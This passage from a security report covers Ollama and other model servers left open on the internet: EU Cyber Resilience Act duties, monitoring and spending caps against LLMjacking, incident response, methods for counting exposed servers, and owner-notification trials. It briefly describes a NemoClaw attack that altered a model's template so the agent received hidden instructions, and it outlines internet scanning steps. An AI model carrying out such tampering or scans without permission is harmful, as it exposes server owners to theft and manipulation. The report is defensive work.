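A login in front of the server would have kept strangers from reaching either flaw, even on an old version. LeakIX argues that without a login, any future flaw in those routes is exposed to the whole internet from the day somebody finds it. Owners still need patches, because a login does not stop an employee or a thief with a stolen key. Owners who cannot do both right away should block public access to the server before updating it.

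### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Software makers have so far been free to decide how to handle defaults and patches. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, limits that freedom for anyone who supplies software commercially in the EU. Its main duties start on two different dates.

From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

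From 11 December 2027, products must have a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. They must also prevent unauthorised access by suitable means, such as authentication. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability and its severity, and may delay this only in justified cases. An unlabelled fix like the one for Bleeding Llama would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

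A product on the market before December 2027 must meet the design requirements only if the maker substantially modifies it afterwards. The reporting duty covers older products too. Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

How much of this applies to an open-source project depends on who runs it and how they make money:

- Free software that nobody supplies as part of a commercial activity is outside the Act, and so are volunteers who contribute code to projects they don't control.
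- Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software meant for commercial use are "stewards". They need a security policy and have to cooperate with the authorities, with some reporting duties, but do not face fines. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, probably belongs here.
- A company that makes money from its open-source program is a manufacturer with the full set of duties. A company that builds somebody else's open-source program into a product it sells is responsible for that product.

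Ollama is free, but the company behind it sells access to cloud models through it. The Act's introductory text lists using software as a platform for other paid services as an example of commercial activity, so the company is probably a manufacturer under the Act.

It is much less certain that the Act would force Ollama to add a login. The company could argue that accepting only local connections is already a secure default. But the Act requires manufacturers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, and after several years of scans it is clearly foreseeable that owners will change the bind address. The argument over CVE-2025-63389 could also have legal consequences. If the authorities accept that the missing login is a known exploitable vulnerability, Ollama could not rely on proxies to provide one in a product covered by the 2027 rules.

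## Detecting and limiting unauthorised use

A login keeps most strangers out of a model server, but someone may have stolen a key, or the owner may have forgotten an old tunnel that still gives access. Companies such as OpenAI monitor their own services for abuse. SentinelLABS points out that exposed Ollama servers run outside that kind of monitoring, which leaves the task to their owners.

A quota or spending cap stops unauthorised use at a known cost, even if nobody is monitoring the server and the owner never identifies the thief.

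### What an owner can watch

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | What Ollama records by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per client | Scanners, runaway programs, unfamiliar addresses | Thieves who send few requests or change address | Time, address, route and duration of each request |
| Tokens generated | Long jobs hidden in a few requests | Probing, changes to models | Nothing, because the counts go only to the client |
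| GPU load | Heavy use at odd hours | Short jobs, mining on the main processor | Nothing |
| Model list | Downloads, renamed or altered models | Stolen inference, entries an intruder has deleted | The current list with dates, but no history |
| Outgoing connections | Downloads from strange addresses, malware sending data out | Replies to a client that connected from outside | No list of connections |
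| New processes | Miners, remote-control programs | Malicious code inside the server program | Nothing |
| Spending on linked accounts | Large-scale theft of paid models | Small test requests | Nothing, because the provider keeps the bill |

Ollama's log has one line per request, with no prompt, model name or token count. A 40-second request to `/api/chat` could come from an employee or a stranger. vLLM publishes running totals of requests and tokens but does not break them down by client. An authentication gateway can record usage for each key, which makes it the best place to keep logs.

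Network addresses are a poor substitute for keys for identifying clients. The developer whose attack tool Sysdig watched in June used one address on the first day and three others two days later, from two Indian internet providers. Clark attributes this to the normal turnover of home connections. A monitor that counted requests per address would have recorded the developer as four unrelated clients.

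Some attacks also use too few requests to stand out in request counts. Stealing the contents of a server's memory through Bleeding Llama took only three requests, according to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026).

GPU load is most useful for detecting unauthorised use when the machine is otherwise quiet. Ollama soon unloads idle models, so a model in GPU memory at four in the morning means that somebody has just used it. Owners should also monitor CPU load, because intruders can mine cryptocurrency without using the GPU. In two break-ins that Microsoft (2026) investigated, the intruders tuned the machine for RandomX, a mining algorithm designed for CPUs.

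Checking the names in the model list isn't enough either, because the NemoClaw attack described earlier changed a model's template but not its name. Cross (2026) explains in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* that the agent software using the model can't see the added instructions. `ollama list` also shows an ID for each model, which Ollama computes from the model's contents, including the template. An owner who saves the names and IDs once and compares them every week would notice the change.

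### What three break-ins would have shown

Microsoft's cases from summer 2026 involved a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow server and a Kestra server. RAGFlow uses an organisation's documents to answer questions, and Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks.

The clearest warning sign in the three cases was that the gateway program on the LiteLLM machine began starting command shells, which a gateway has little reason to do. Someone glancing at the process list might have missed the intrusion, because the intruders had named one of their programs `python3` and LiteLLM itself runs on Python. The program was given away by where it came from. The intruders also tried three tools for sending stolen keys out, in case a filter blocked one of them.

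The disguised malware that Akamai analysed could run commands under the same account as Ollama. An unfamiliar process under that account is worth investigating, but Ollama also starts a separate process when it loads a model, so the owner first needs to know which processes are normal.

Process monitoring would have helped much less on the RAGFlow server, because the intruders altered the application's own start-up files so that RAGFlow copied each new provider key as it was entered. Monitoring for file changes would have caught this. Several days earlier, a stranger had apparently tested the server by making it fetch an outside address, so anyone watching outgoing connections would have had time to act.

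The Kestra intruders ran a downloaded script without saving it to disk and stored the results in Kestra's database, so a file monitor had less to detect.

Microsoft concludes that defenders should look for combinations of events, such as an unexpected shell followed by access to secrets and then a connection to an unknown address. Microsoft sells software that does this, but the advice is sound because each event on its own can have an innocent explanation.

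### Rapid7's scan of 10 November

Rapid7 looked for intruders' traces on real servers instead of decoys, by reading the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), it found names that it reads as signs of outside activity. Cornelißen gives the main types:

| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Markers such as `zzvitals-beacon` or `verif_sys`, some containing the server's own IP address | 3,091 |
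| Models downloaded from a bare IP address | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway download sites | 1,721 |
| Models named `gpt-4o`, `gpt-4` or `claude-3-opus`, probably small models under false names | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as password lists | 55 |

The counts add up to 7,874, but a server with several kinds of trace is counted more than once. Germany had the most open servers (1,306), ahead of China (1,130) and the United States (1,097).

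Some markers from June were still there in November, so those owners had probably not checked their model lists for five months.

The share of servers with suspicious names, 54.8%, may differ from the share that were broken into. GreyNoise thought similar downloads on its decoys probably came from researchers and bug hunters, and a single scanner can leave such names on thousands of servers.

The false names are the weakest evidence. Ollama's documentation suggests copying a local model to an OpenAI name when a program requires one, so some owners will have created these entries themselves. If all 1,190 were legitimate and had no other trace of unauthorised use, 3,019 servers would remain, or 39%. Decoys also complicate the count. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warned that exposure figures should exclude machines that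 are probably decoys.

The method also misses much unauthorised use, because a stranger who only runs a model adds nothing to the list and an intruder can delete an entry afterwards. Attempts to change models were also rare on the Ollure decoys. A clean list on the other 3,466 servers is therefore weak evidence that no stranger had used them.

Rapid7 also found that 79% of the servers, or roughly 6,000, listed at least one model that runs on Ollama's cloud machines. A stranger could use the owner's account only if the owner had signed in. A listed cloud model does not prove that the owner had done so, and a stranger may even have added the entry. The share of servers with a usable account could therefore be far below 79%. Rapid7 sent no prompts and found no confirmed abuse of a subscription. Sending each server a prompt would show which accounts were usable, but at the owners' expense.

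### Theft through linked cloud accounts

Most confirmed thefts from paid accounts involve stolen cloud credentials. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several of these thefts in 2026. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 model requests in under eight hours. In another, Sugue reports, a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited access while the victim's bill reached almost $1 million.

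A monthly invoice arrives too late to serve as a warning. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Mandiant contrasting these thefts with cryptocurrency mining, which uses up resources gradually. Google expects criminals to favour stolen models over mining from now on. But two of Microsoft's three cases involved miners, and the intruders on the LiteLLM gateway also took provider keys, so an owner should expect both.

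Daily spending alerts are better, but thieves can stay below the threshold at first. *Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети* (Antipov, 2026) describes attackers who work out what a stolen Amazon cloud key is worth by sending a prompt as short as the word "ping", which costs next to nothing. No sensible spending threshold would catch that, but an alert when a key first calls a model might.

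In several cases described by Mandiant, thieves switched on cloud AI services that the victims had never enabled. Mandiant advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. For a company that does not use these services, an activation is one of the best signs of unauthorised use, because it should almost never happen by accident.

One attacker exploited a weakness in alerts for individual accounts by repeatedly creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, which are accounts for programs. The attacker also watched the billing page to see how much the victim owed. Each account might have looked normal by itself, so the owner also needs an alert on the total bill.

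### Why good detectors produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's gateway handles one million requests a day, and 100 of them are abusive. A detector catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.9%

At one minute each, checking every alarm would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The detector is fairly accurate, but abuse is so rare that even a small error rate on legitimate requests produces more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 10,500.

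Counting flags per client leaves far fewer alarms to investigate. Suppose the million requests come from 2,000 clients, about 500 each, and the 100 abusive ones come from two stolen keys. An average honest client then gets five false flags a day, while each stolen key gets about 48 from its abusive requests, plus a few false ones. An honest client would almost never reach 20 flags by chance, so if the company investigates only clients with 20 or more, it has two clients to investigate instead of ten thousand alarms.

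Real false alarms are spread less evenly across clients. A company's security testers write about attacks all day and might collect 60 flags each. A per-client baseline compares each client with its own past, so 60 flags from a tester is normal but 20 from an accountant is not. Building the baseline takes a few weeks of records, and if a thief is already active during those weeks, the stolen use is counted as normal. The method also fails if the 100 abusive requests come from 100 different keys, because one extra flag per client doesn't stand out.

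Quotas also reduce the work, because the gateway automatically refuses requests that exceed them. If an employee normally uses 50,000 tokens a day and has a daily quota of 200,000, a thief with that employee's key can use at most 200,000. Without the quota, a single output stream at 30 tokens per second would produce about 2.6 million a day. Staff need to review only the clients that reach their quota. Some of these will be legitimate users with a deadline, so someone has to be able to raise the limit quickly.

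Most owners of small servers don't need a detector. A household with three devices can treat any request from a fourth as suspicious, along with any request to an internal decoy server.

### Whether to log prompts

Request counts can show that somebody is using the server heavily, but they seldom show the purpose, which prompts can reveal. Sysdig reconstructed an entire attack tool from prompts, including the phrases `VAPTb3gin` and `VAPTfin` that the tool used to check whether a break-in had worked.

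Clark recommends looking for such paired markers and for prompts that demand output in a strict format. The markers are excellent evidence of this one tool until its developer changes them, but the strict format is poor evidence because ordinary business software routinely requests structured output from models. The tool's prompts also described its targets as authorised, as a legitimate security tester's prompts would.

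Storing the text of requests and responses can be cheap. An exchange of 800 tokens is about 3 kilobytes of text, so a million exchanges a day take up roughly 3 gigabytes. Keeping them for 90 days at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost around $6 a month. Coding agents need much more space because they resend the whole conversation with each request. At 50,000 tokens per request, a million requests a day would take up 200 gigabytes, and keeping them for 90 days would cost about $360 a month before compression. Searchable logging services often charge far more than plain storage.

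Privacy is the stronger objection to logging prompts. People paste contracts, medical questions and passwords into prompts, and an intruder who gets into the log can copy them all. In the LiteLLM break-in, the intruders used a stolen database password to copy records from the gateway's database. If the gateway had saved prompts there, the intruders could have copied those too. Prompts from identifiable people are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so an organisation needs a legal basis for keeping them and must delete them when it no longer needs them.

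For most organisations, a reasonable compromise is to log the time, key, model, route and token counts of every request and keep those logs for a few months. They would save full prompts only for flagged requests, and keep them for a week or two on a separate machine that few people can access. If the detector misses an attack, nobody will be able to read its prompts later.

The gateway can fill part of that gap by storing a hash of each system prompt instead of the text. The developer Sysdig described reused each version of the tool's instructions word for word in dozens of requests. If a new hash suddenly appears dozens of times, the owner can infer that a new program is using the server, but not what it does. Applications that put the date or a user's name in the system prompt would constantly produce new hashes, so this method works best on servers with few, stable applications.

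For home users, the choice hardly arises, because a person who doesn't look at the request log will not read a prompt log either.

### Spending caps and rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many requests a client can make or tokens it can use in a given time, and a spending cap restricts the total cost. Neither requires anyone to decide which requests are abusive.

The thieves in Mandiant's case made more than 500,000 requests in eight hours. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have held them to 28,800, a reduction of about 94%. Requests vary greatly in price, so a limit on tokens or spending would cap losses more reliably.

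Owners should check what their provider's "budget" setting does. Many budgets only send a warning, and billing data can arrive hours late. At the rate of $100,000 a day that Mandiant saw in some cases, an eight-hour delay costs about $33,000. A hard cap makes the provider refuse further requests. Prepaid credit has the same effect if automatic top-ups are off.

Microsoft recommends giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit, so that nobody has to share the master key. Mandiant also advises restricting keys to particular models. A key that works only with a cheap model is worth little to a reseller, and the restriction does not affect applications that never use the expensive models.

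An intruder with administrator access can raise caps, so only an account whose credentials are not on the server should be able to change them. A limit on each account does little against someone who keeps creating new accounts, so the owner also needs a cap on the whole bill.

A spending cap stops legitimate users as well as thieves. If a thief uses up a shared daily budget by ten in the morning, the company's chatbot stops working for the rest of the day. Separate caps for each application limit the damage. A company whose customers depend on the model may prefer a generous cap with an early warning, and accept a larger possible loss.

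On a server that runs only local models, the hardware limits how much unauthorised use can cost, and a rate limit serves to keep the model available for its owner. nginx can limit requests by IP address with a few lines of configuration, but a visitor with many addresses can get around this, so limits for each API key are more reliable.

### After a suspicious finding

An unfamiliar model may belong to a colleague, so the owner should ask before doing anything drastic. The owner should not run the model or open any address that appears in its name. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised if nobody can explain the model.

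Reinstalling the system is a strict response to a marker, which any visitor to an open server can create without breaking into the machine. But an ordinary installation keeps too few records to show that nothing else happened. Reinstalling a spare home computer takes an evening. A company with a complicated server might reasonably have a specialist examine it first.

Cornelißen's order of response is sensible, with one complication over credentials:

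1. **Isolate the server.** Disconnect it from the network but leave it running if possible, because malware like the kind Akamai found hides in memory and switching off destroys that evidence. Companies should call in their security team at this point.

2. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the model list with its IDs, the logs, the running processes and, if possible, a copy of the disk. Docker users should do this before they update anything, because deleting a container also deletes its logs.

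3. **Replace the credentials, using a clean device.** Cancel every key and password that was on the server or accessible from it. On a gateway, this includes the provider keys, the master key, the database password and the keys issued to users, since the LiteLLM intruders went after all four. If the server was signed in to Ollama, revoke its key in the account settings and look for unfamiliar usage. A server that was open while running a version of Ollama older than 0.17.1 needs new credentials even if it has no other traces, because Bleeding Llama could leak API keys from memory.

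4. **Rebuild the machine.** Deleting the strange model or the miner isn't enough. On the LiteLLM server, the intruders had added their own login key, set hidden programs to restart themselves and protected files against deletion. Review old configuration files before copying them to the new installation.

5. **Check the connected systems.** Rapid7 found embedding models, which convert text into numbers for searching, on 28% of the open servers, and suspects that many of them serve systems that search internal documents. The Kestra intruders could read settings from other containers on the same machine, so passwords stored in those containers need replacing too. If somebody altered a model, tell the people who relied on its answers.

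6. **Meet any duty to report.** If the incident involved personal data, an organisation under the GDPR generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless a risk to the people concerned is unlikely.

The owner should cancel the old keys immediately but enter new ones only after rebuilding the server, even though every application that depends on them will stop working in the meantime. The altered RAGFlow program copied provider keys as someone entered them, so an owner who replaced a stolen key on that server would have given the thief the new one.

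The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline may arrive before the rebuild is finished, but an organisation can report what it knows within that time and add details later. It should therefore bring in its data protection officer as soon as personal data might be involved. The duty to report does not normally apply when only computing time was stolen, or when the server belongs to a private person and handles only household matters.

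## Finding and counting exposed servers

Nobody keeps a register of model servers, so anyone who wants to warn the owners of exposed ones first has to find them by scanning the internet. Published totals for exposed Ollama servers alone range from 1,139 to about 300,000. The teams counted different things over different periods, and some included decoys. The number of open Ollama servers on any one day is probably around 10,000.

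### How a scan works

Model servers are easy to find because, as Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* explains, they use predictable ports and describe themselves to anyone who asks. A defender looking for Ollama servers would typically go through six steps:

1. Send a small packet to port 11434 on every IPv4 address and note which addresses accept a connection. One machine with a fast line can do this in under an hour.
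2. Request the front page, because other programs may use the same port. Ollama replies with the words "Ollama is running".
3. Read the version number and the list of models. The version shows which patches are missing.
4. Check whether the server wants a login. A 401 or 403 error usually means that it does, or that a proxy in front of it does.
5. Remove decoys and servers that appear twice.
6. Look up each address in the public registries, which name the organisation that holds it and usually give an address for complaints.

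The fourth step is not conclusive, because a server that returns its model list may still have a proxy protecting the chat route. The surest test is to send a prompt. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes prompting about 10,600 servers, trying every model on each server's list. About 1,500 servers answered at least one of two questions. The others may have required a login, or they may have been too slow or short of memory, so 1,500 is a minimum for the number of servers a stranger could use.

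The sixth step seldom identifies the server's owner, because the registry names the hosting company for a rented machine and the internet provider for a home connection. Operators of exposed industrial control systems are hard to reach for the same reason. About 70% of those systems are on consumer and mobile networks, where the records name the carrier, according to *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026).

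### Where the errors come from

Decoys can double a count of exposed servers. On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, more than half of them on a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts on that network were running 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, had more than 26. Real machines seldom run dozens of unrelated services, but a decoy that imitates many programs does. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, leaving 10,600. This filter would not catch a decoy like Ollure, which listens only on Ollama's port.

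Scans of Ollama's default port, 11434, miss servers on **non-standard ports**. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers Censys found were on such ports. Some were on ordinary web ports, and others on numbers such as 11435, which Censys suspects the owners chose to hide their servers. Scanning every port takes much longer. At 45 minutes per port, one machine would need more than five years to cover all 65,535.

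**Changing addresses** inflate cumulative host counts. If 500 home servers each got a new address every week, a year of scans would count them as 26,000 hosts.

**Proxies** can hide a server or make one server look like many. Many websites route their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, so a scanner finds only that company's address. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 AI services under one domain, all at two Cloudflare addresses. From outside, nobody can tell whether these are thousands of programs or one machine reachable under thousands of names.

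**IPv6** is too large to scan in full. A single home network normally has 2^64 addresses, and trying them all at a million probes a second would take more than 500,000 years. Scanners therefore work from lists of IPv6 addresses already seen in use. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable Exchange Server Report* (2021) describes daily scans that cover all of IPv4 but only such a list for IPv6. Home computers exposed only over IPv6 are probably missing from most published totals.

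### Reconciling the totals

| Counted by | Date | Method | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Search of the FOFA index | Ollama services, including those that did not answer | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, published January 2026 | Repeated scans | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Shodan, in insecurestack | September 2025 | Search index | Reachable servers | 1,139 |
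| Shodan, in insecurestack | April 2026 | Search index | Reachable servers | Over 25,000 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Scan of all ports | Reachable hosts | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Its own scanner | Servers without a login | 12,269 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimate | Exposed servers | About 300,000 |
| Intruder | 2026 | Requests to some 5,200 servers | Servers that answered | 31%, or about 1,600 |
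| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Scan, then reading the model lists | Open servers | 7,675 |

The SentinelLABS total is the easiest to reconcile with the others. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If it counted each host at most once a day, a snapshot on an average day would have contained about that many hosts, close to Censys's 21,100 and Shodan's 25,000. The total number of distinct hosts is seven times larger because hosts came and went, or changed address, over the 293 days.

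Hou and colleagues' figure is harder to interpret than a count of servers online at one moment. It comes from FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and an index of this kind can include servers that have since gone offline. FOFA also counts services rather than machines, so a decoy that imitates Ollama on a hundred ports adds a hundred to the total.

The breakdown by port suggests that Hou and colleagues counted many decoys as real servers. Their search for Ollama included its default port, 11434, but only 32,355 (21%) of the Ollama services they found were on that port. The ten ports in their breakdown account for fewer than 44,000 Ollama services, which leaves more than 111,000 on unusual ports. Censys, by contrast, found most Ollama servers on the default port, and most of the Amazon hosts it suspected of being decoys on other ports. Hou and colleagues checked samples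 of their results by hand and estimated that 2.8% were false positives, but they were checking whether a service looked like the right program, and decoys are designed to pass that test. The 22,831 services that answered their requests are a better basis for comparison with the other snapshots, which have similar totals.

Shodan's count of exposed servers rose from 1,139 to over 25,000 in seven months, mostly because its coverage improved. Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Shodan listed 1,139, so the servers were already there. Insecurestack also attributes part of the increase to better indexing.

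Cyera's figure of 300,000 is almost certainly much too high as an estimate of how many Ollama servers Bleeding Llama threatened on a given day in May 2026. It is more than ten times any of the snapshots. It is close to the 320,102 services of all kinds that Hou and colleagues found, and would also be a believable total for several years of accumulated records.

The estimate of about 10,000 is based on the counts by Censys (without likely decoys), LeakIX and Rapid7, which all fall between 7,600 and 12,300. The counts don't show a trend, because each company used its own method. LeakIX and Rapid7 found similar numbers of servers in Germany (1,364 and 1,306), but Rapid7 found 40% fewer than LeakIX in the United States. American owners may have closed their servers between February and November, or Rapid7 may have excluded more decoys.

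The four largest hosting networks LeakIX names account for only a third of the exposed servers in its data, which is too few to support its conclusion that the servers are cloud machines and not hobbyists' home computers.

### How long servers stay exposed

A single scan and a total accumulated over many scans give opposite impressions of how long servers stay exposed. Many of the SentinelLABS hosts appeared only once, so the typical host in the accumulated total looks short-lived. But persistent hosts produced most of the observations, so they would have made up about three-quarters of the hosts in a scan on an average day. Warnings sent after a single scan will therefore go mostly to owners whose servers have been up for months.

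Some of those persistent hosts are probably decoys, which companies tend to leave running on fixed addresses. Rapid7's scan is better evidence about real machines because it found markers from June still present in November, which shows that some servers were open at both times. Neither source tracks individual servers from opening to closing, and a server that changes address looks the same as one that has closed, so the typical length of exposure remains uncertain.

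### Censys's growth figure

Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months, from 164,088 addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The count covers 44 products, most of which are not model servers. The most common, with 113,926 hosts, is n8n, a workflow automation program that can connect AI agents to other services.

About half of the increase may come from control panels for one new product, the AI agent OpenClaw, if the total includes them. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that Censys also found more than 54,000 of these panels. The first version with a panel came out in January 2026, so there were none to count the previous October. Sabin also notes that the findings don't establish whether the exposed systems are open to attack.

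Censys's July preview, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026), gives different totals for the same nine months, with about 183,000 addresses at the start and 294,000 at the end, across 43 tools. The two starting figures differ by about 19,000, although both describe October 2025. The growth rate hardly changes, so it is more trustworthy than either total. Underhill reports that LiteLLM grew by 97%. Ollama could have grown much more slowly, since the overall rate doesn't show how much each tool grew.

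### When scanning becomes intrusion

| Action | What it reveals | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the port, reading the version | The software and its missing patches | Practically none |
| Reading the model list | Installed models, sometimes a project's or customer's name | Practically none |
| Reading a model's details | Possibly the owner's standing instructions | A loss of confidentiality |
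| Sending a test prompt | Whether strangers can run the model | Some electricity and a possible delay |
| Downloading, creating or deleting a model | Whether strangers can change the server | An altered machine |

A scan for a warning campaign rarely needs more than the list of models on each server. Rapid7 stopped there and sent no prompts. Censys sent each model two questions, one of which asked it to repeat its prompt, although Censys could have learned that a server was usable by asking about the weather. Most of the replies were stock phrases, but some revealed what the server was for. One bot quoted scripture, and several discussed mental health.

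A gentler test is to send the chat route a request for a model that does not exist. An open Ollama server returns an error saying the model was not found, which shows, without running a model, that the route requires no login. The test doesn't prove that the installed models work, but the owner needs to know about the missing login either way.

Changing anything on the server is much harder to justify. In the campaign that GreyNoise attributed to probable security researchers, decoys received instructions from 62 addresses in 27 countries to download from outside servers. GreyNoise thought the campaign's scale and its timing over the Christmas holidays suggested people pushing the limits of acceptable research. An owner who finds a strange entry in the model list cannot know that its author meant well, and may spend days rebuilding the machine.

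EU criminal law draws a similar line. Directive 2013/40 requires EU countries to punish deliberate access to a computer system without right, at least when the person gets past a security measure. An open server has no such measure, so this minimum rule may not cover someone who reads its model list. Deleting or altering data without right is a separate offence that does not depend on a security measure. Sending a test prompt falls between reading the list and altering data, since it changes nothing but uses the machine without permission. National laws can be stricter, and anyone scanning the whole internet has to consider all of them.

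### What NIS2 allows national response teams to do

The EU's NIS2 directive (Directive 2022/2555) gives national computer security incident response teams an explicit basis for some scanning. Article 11 allows two kinds:

- A team may scan the publicly accessible systems of "essential" and "important" entities without being asked. The scan must be non-intrusive and must not harm their services. Its purpose is to find vulnerable or badly configured systems and inform the organisations concerned.
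- If one of these organisations requests it, the team can scan its systems for vulnerabilities that could have a significant impact.

Essential and important entities are mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. A hospital's model server would normally qualify, but a student's computer or a ten-person design studio would not. A response team needs a basis in national law to scan systems that don't qualify, or it can use data others have collected.

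The directive does not define "non-intrusive". Reading a server's version and model list almost certainly qualifies. Sending a test prompt is doubtful, because it can make Ollama unload the model the owner's staff are using and load another, which would breach the rule against harming services.

### Scanning one's own network

An organisation that scans its own addresses avoids most of these problems. It has permission, knows whom to call, and can be thorough. A company with 256 public addresses could try every port on all of them with about 17 million probes, which would take under five hours at 1,000 probes a second.

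Several tools can recognise the software. Rapid7's *Ollama info* documents a free module for the Metasploit testing program that identifies Ollama servers and lists their models. According to insecurestack, Tenable's Nessus scanner has since March 2026 included a check for Ollama servers that require no login.

The company should scan from outside its network to find servers that strangers can reach, and from inside to find servers that a single router rule would expose. An administrator who can log in to a machine can list the programs accepting connections, which also finds servers on unusual ports and IPv6 addresses.

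The hard part is knowing which addresses to scan. An employee may have rented a GPU server with a personal credit card, or put a company model on a computer at home. Censys's chief executive, Zakir Durumeric, told Sabin that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building their own AI applications. Expense claims and cloud bills can reveal servers that a scan of the company's known addresses would miss.

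### Shadowserver's free reports

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation, scans the internet every day and sends free reports of what it finds to network operators and national response teams. Each report covers only the addresses its recipient is responsible for. Shadowserver also publishes totals by country.

In November 2026, Shadowserver added AI attack frameworks to its scans. These programs use a model to find and exploit weaknesses with little human help. *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November, about 500 more than the day before. Shadowserver looks for 15 frameworks, including Strix, the agent that somebody directed at the French auction house. Some of the copies belong to legitimate security testers. The scans find the program that carries out an attack, but that program may use a model on another server.

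It is less certain that the reports cover ordinary model servers. Shadowserver's *Device Identification Report* (2021) describes the report that includes the attack frameworks. That report lists the kinds of device on a network but does not indicate whether they are vulnerable, so Ollama would fit there. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable HTTP Report* (2021) describes another report, which concentrates on flaws that let strangers run code without logging in. An Ollama server with the Probllama flaw would meet that description, but a fully patched server with no login would not. Network operators can settle this for their own networks by subscribing and comparing the reports with a scan of port 11434.

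### Whether public search engines help intruders

Shodan, Censys and FOFA let people search for exposed servers without scanning anything themselves. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe how companies, governments and researchers use such data to fix vulnerabilities and uncover attackers' infrastructure. Intruders can use the same data to choose targets, and Pillar's account of Bizarre Bazaar suggests that some do.

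Closing the search engines would probably not stop capable intruders, who can scan one port on every IPv4 address in an hour. Zenity Labs' decoys recorded tens of thousands of requests from hundreds of addresses in five months, so plenty of people already do their own scanning. The search engines matter more to unskilled intruders, and to defenders who lack the time or legal protection to scan.

Scanning projects also have to decide how much detail to publish. LeakIX makes its results searchable and lets owners ask for removal, but the owners who most need removal don't know that their server is exposed. Shadowserver publishes totals and sends addresses only to the responsible network, which gives defenders most of the benefit without publishing a list of targets. However, this approach relies on the network operator to pass the warning on.

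## Notifying owners and what it achieves

Many owners don't know that their server is open, so the obvious response is to tell them. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes disclosure, in which the finder of a new flaw contacts the people who can fix it, from notification, which alerts owners to known weaknesses in systems already in use. A notification campaign alerts many owners at once.

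A message closes a server only if five things happen in turn:

1. The sender finds a contact for the server.
2. The message arrives.
3. Somebody reads it.
4. The reader believes it.
5. The owner closes the server or adds a login.

Suppose a campaign targets the 23,000 persistent hosts in the SentinelLABS survey. The sender finds a contact for 80% of them, and 60% of the messages arrive. Among owners whom the messages reach, the share who fix the problem rises by 15 percentage points. This figure covers the last three steps together.

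- Servers with a contact: 23,000 × 0.80 = 18,400
- Messages that arrive: 18,400 × 0.60 = 11,040
- Extra servers closed: 11,040 × 0.15 = 1,656

The campaign would close about 1,650 servers (7% of the total) that would otherwise have stayed open. All three percentages are assumptions, and the starting number is uncertain because some persistent hosts are probably decoys. The same percentages give 720 servers when applied to the roughly 10,000 that are open on any one day.

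### Trials with a control group

Some owners fix a problem without being notified, so researchers measure the effect of notification by comparing the owners they notify with a control group of similar owners whom they notify later.

*Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) describes an early trial of notifying owners about Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read the memory of many secure web servers. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, the researchers collected 4,648 complaints addresses for networks with vulnerable servers. They wrote to a random half on 28 April and to the rest on 7 May. Eight days after the first mailing, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of the second group, which had not yet been notified.

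*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested different kinds of notice on three problems: industrial control systems open to the internet, machines whose firewalls were laxer over IPv6 than over IPv4, and amplifiers, which are misconfigured servers that attackers use to multiply the traffic they aim at a victim. For the first two problems, the best method raised the share of contacts who fixed something within two weeks by about 11 percentage points. For amplifiers, no kind of notice made a significant difference. The IPv6 result is slightly weaker evidence than the others because the team felt obliged to notify everyone, so it used the 25 days before the mailing as its control.

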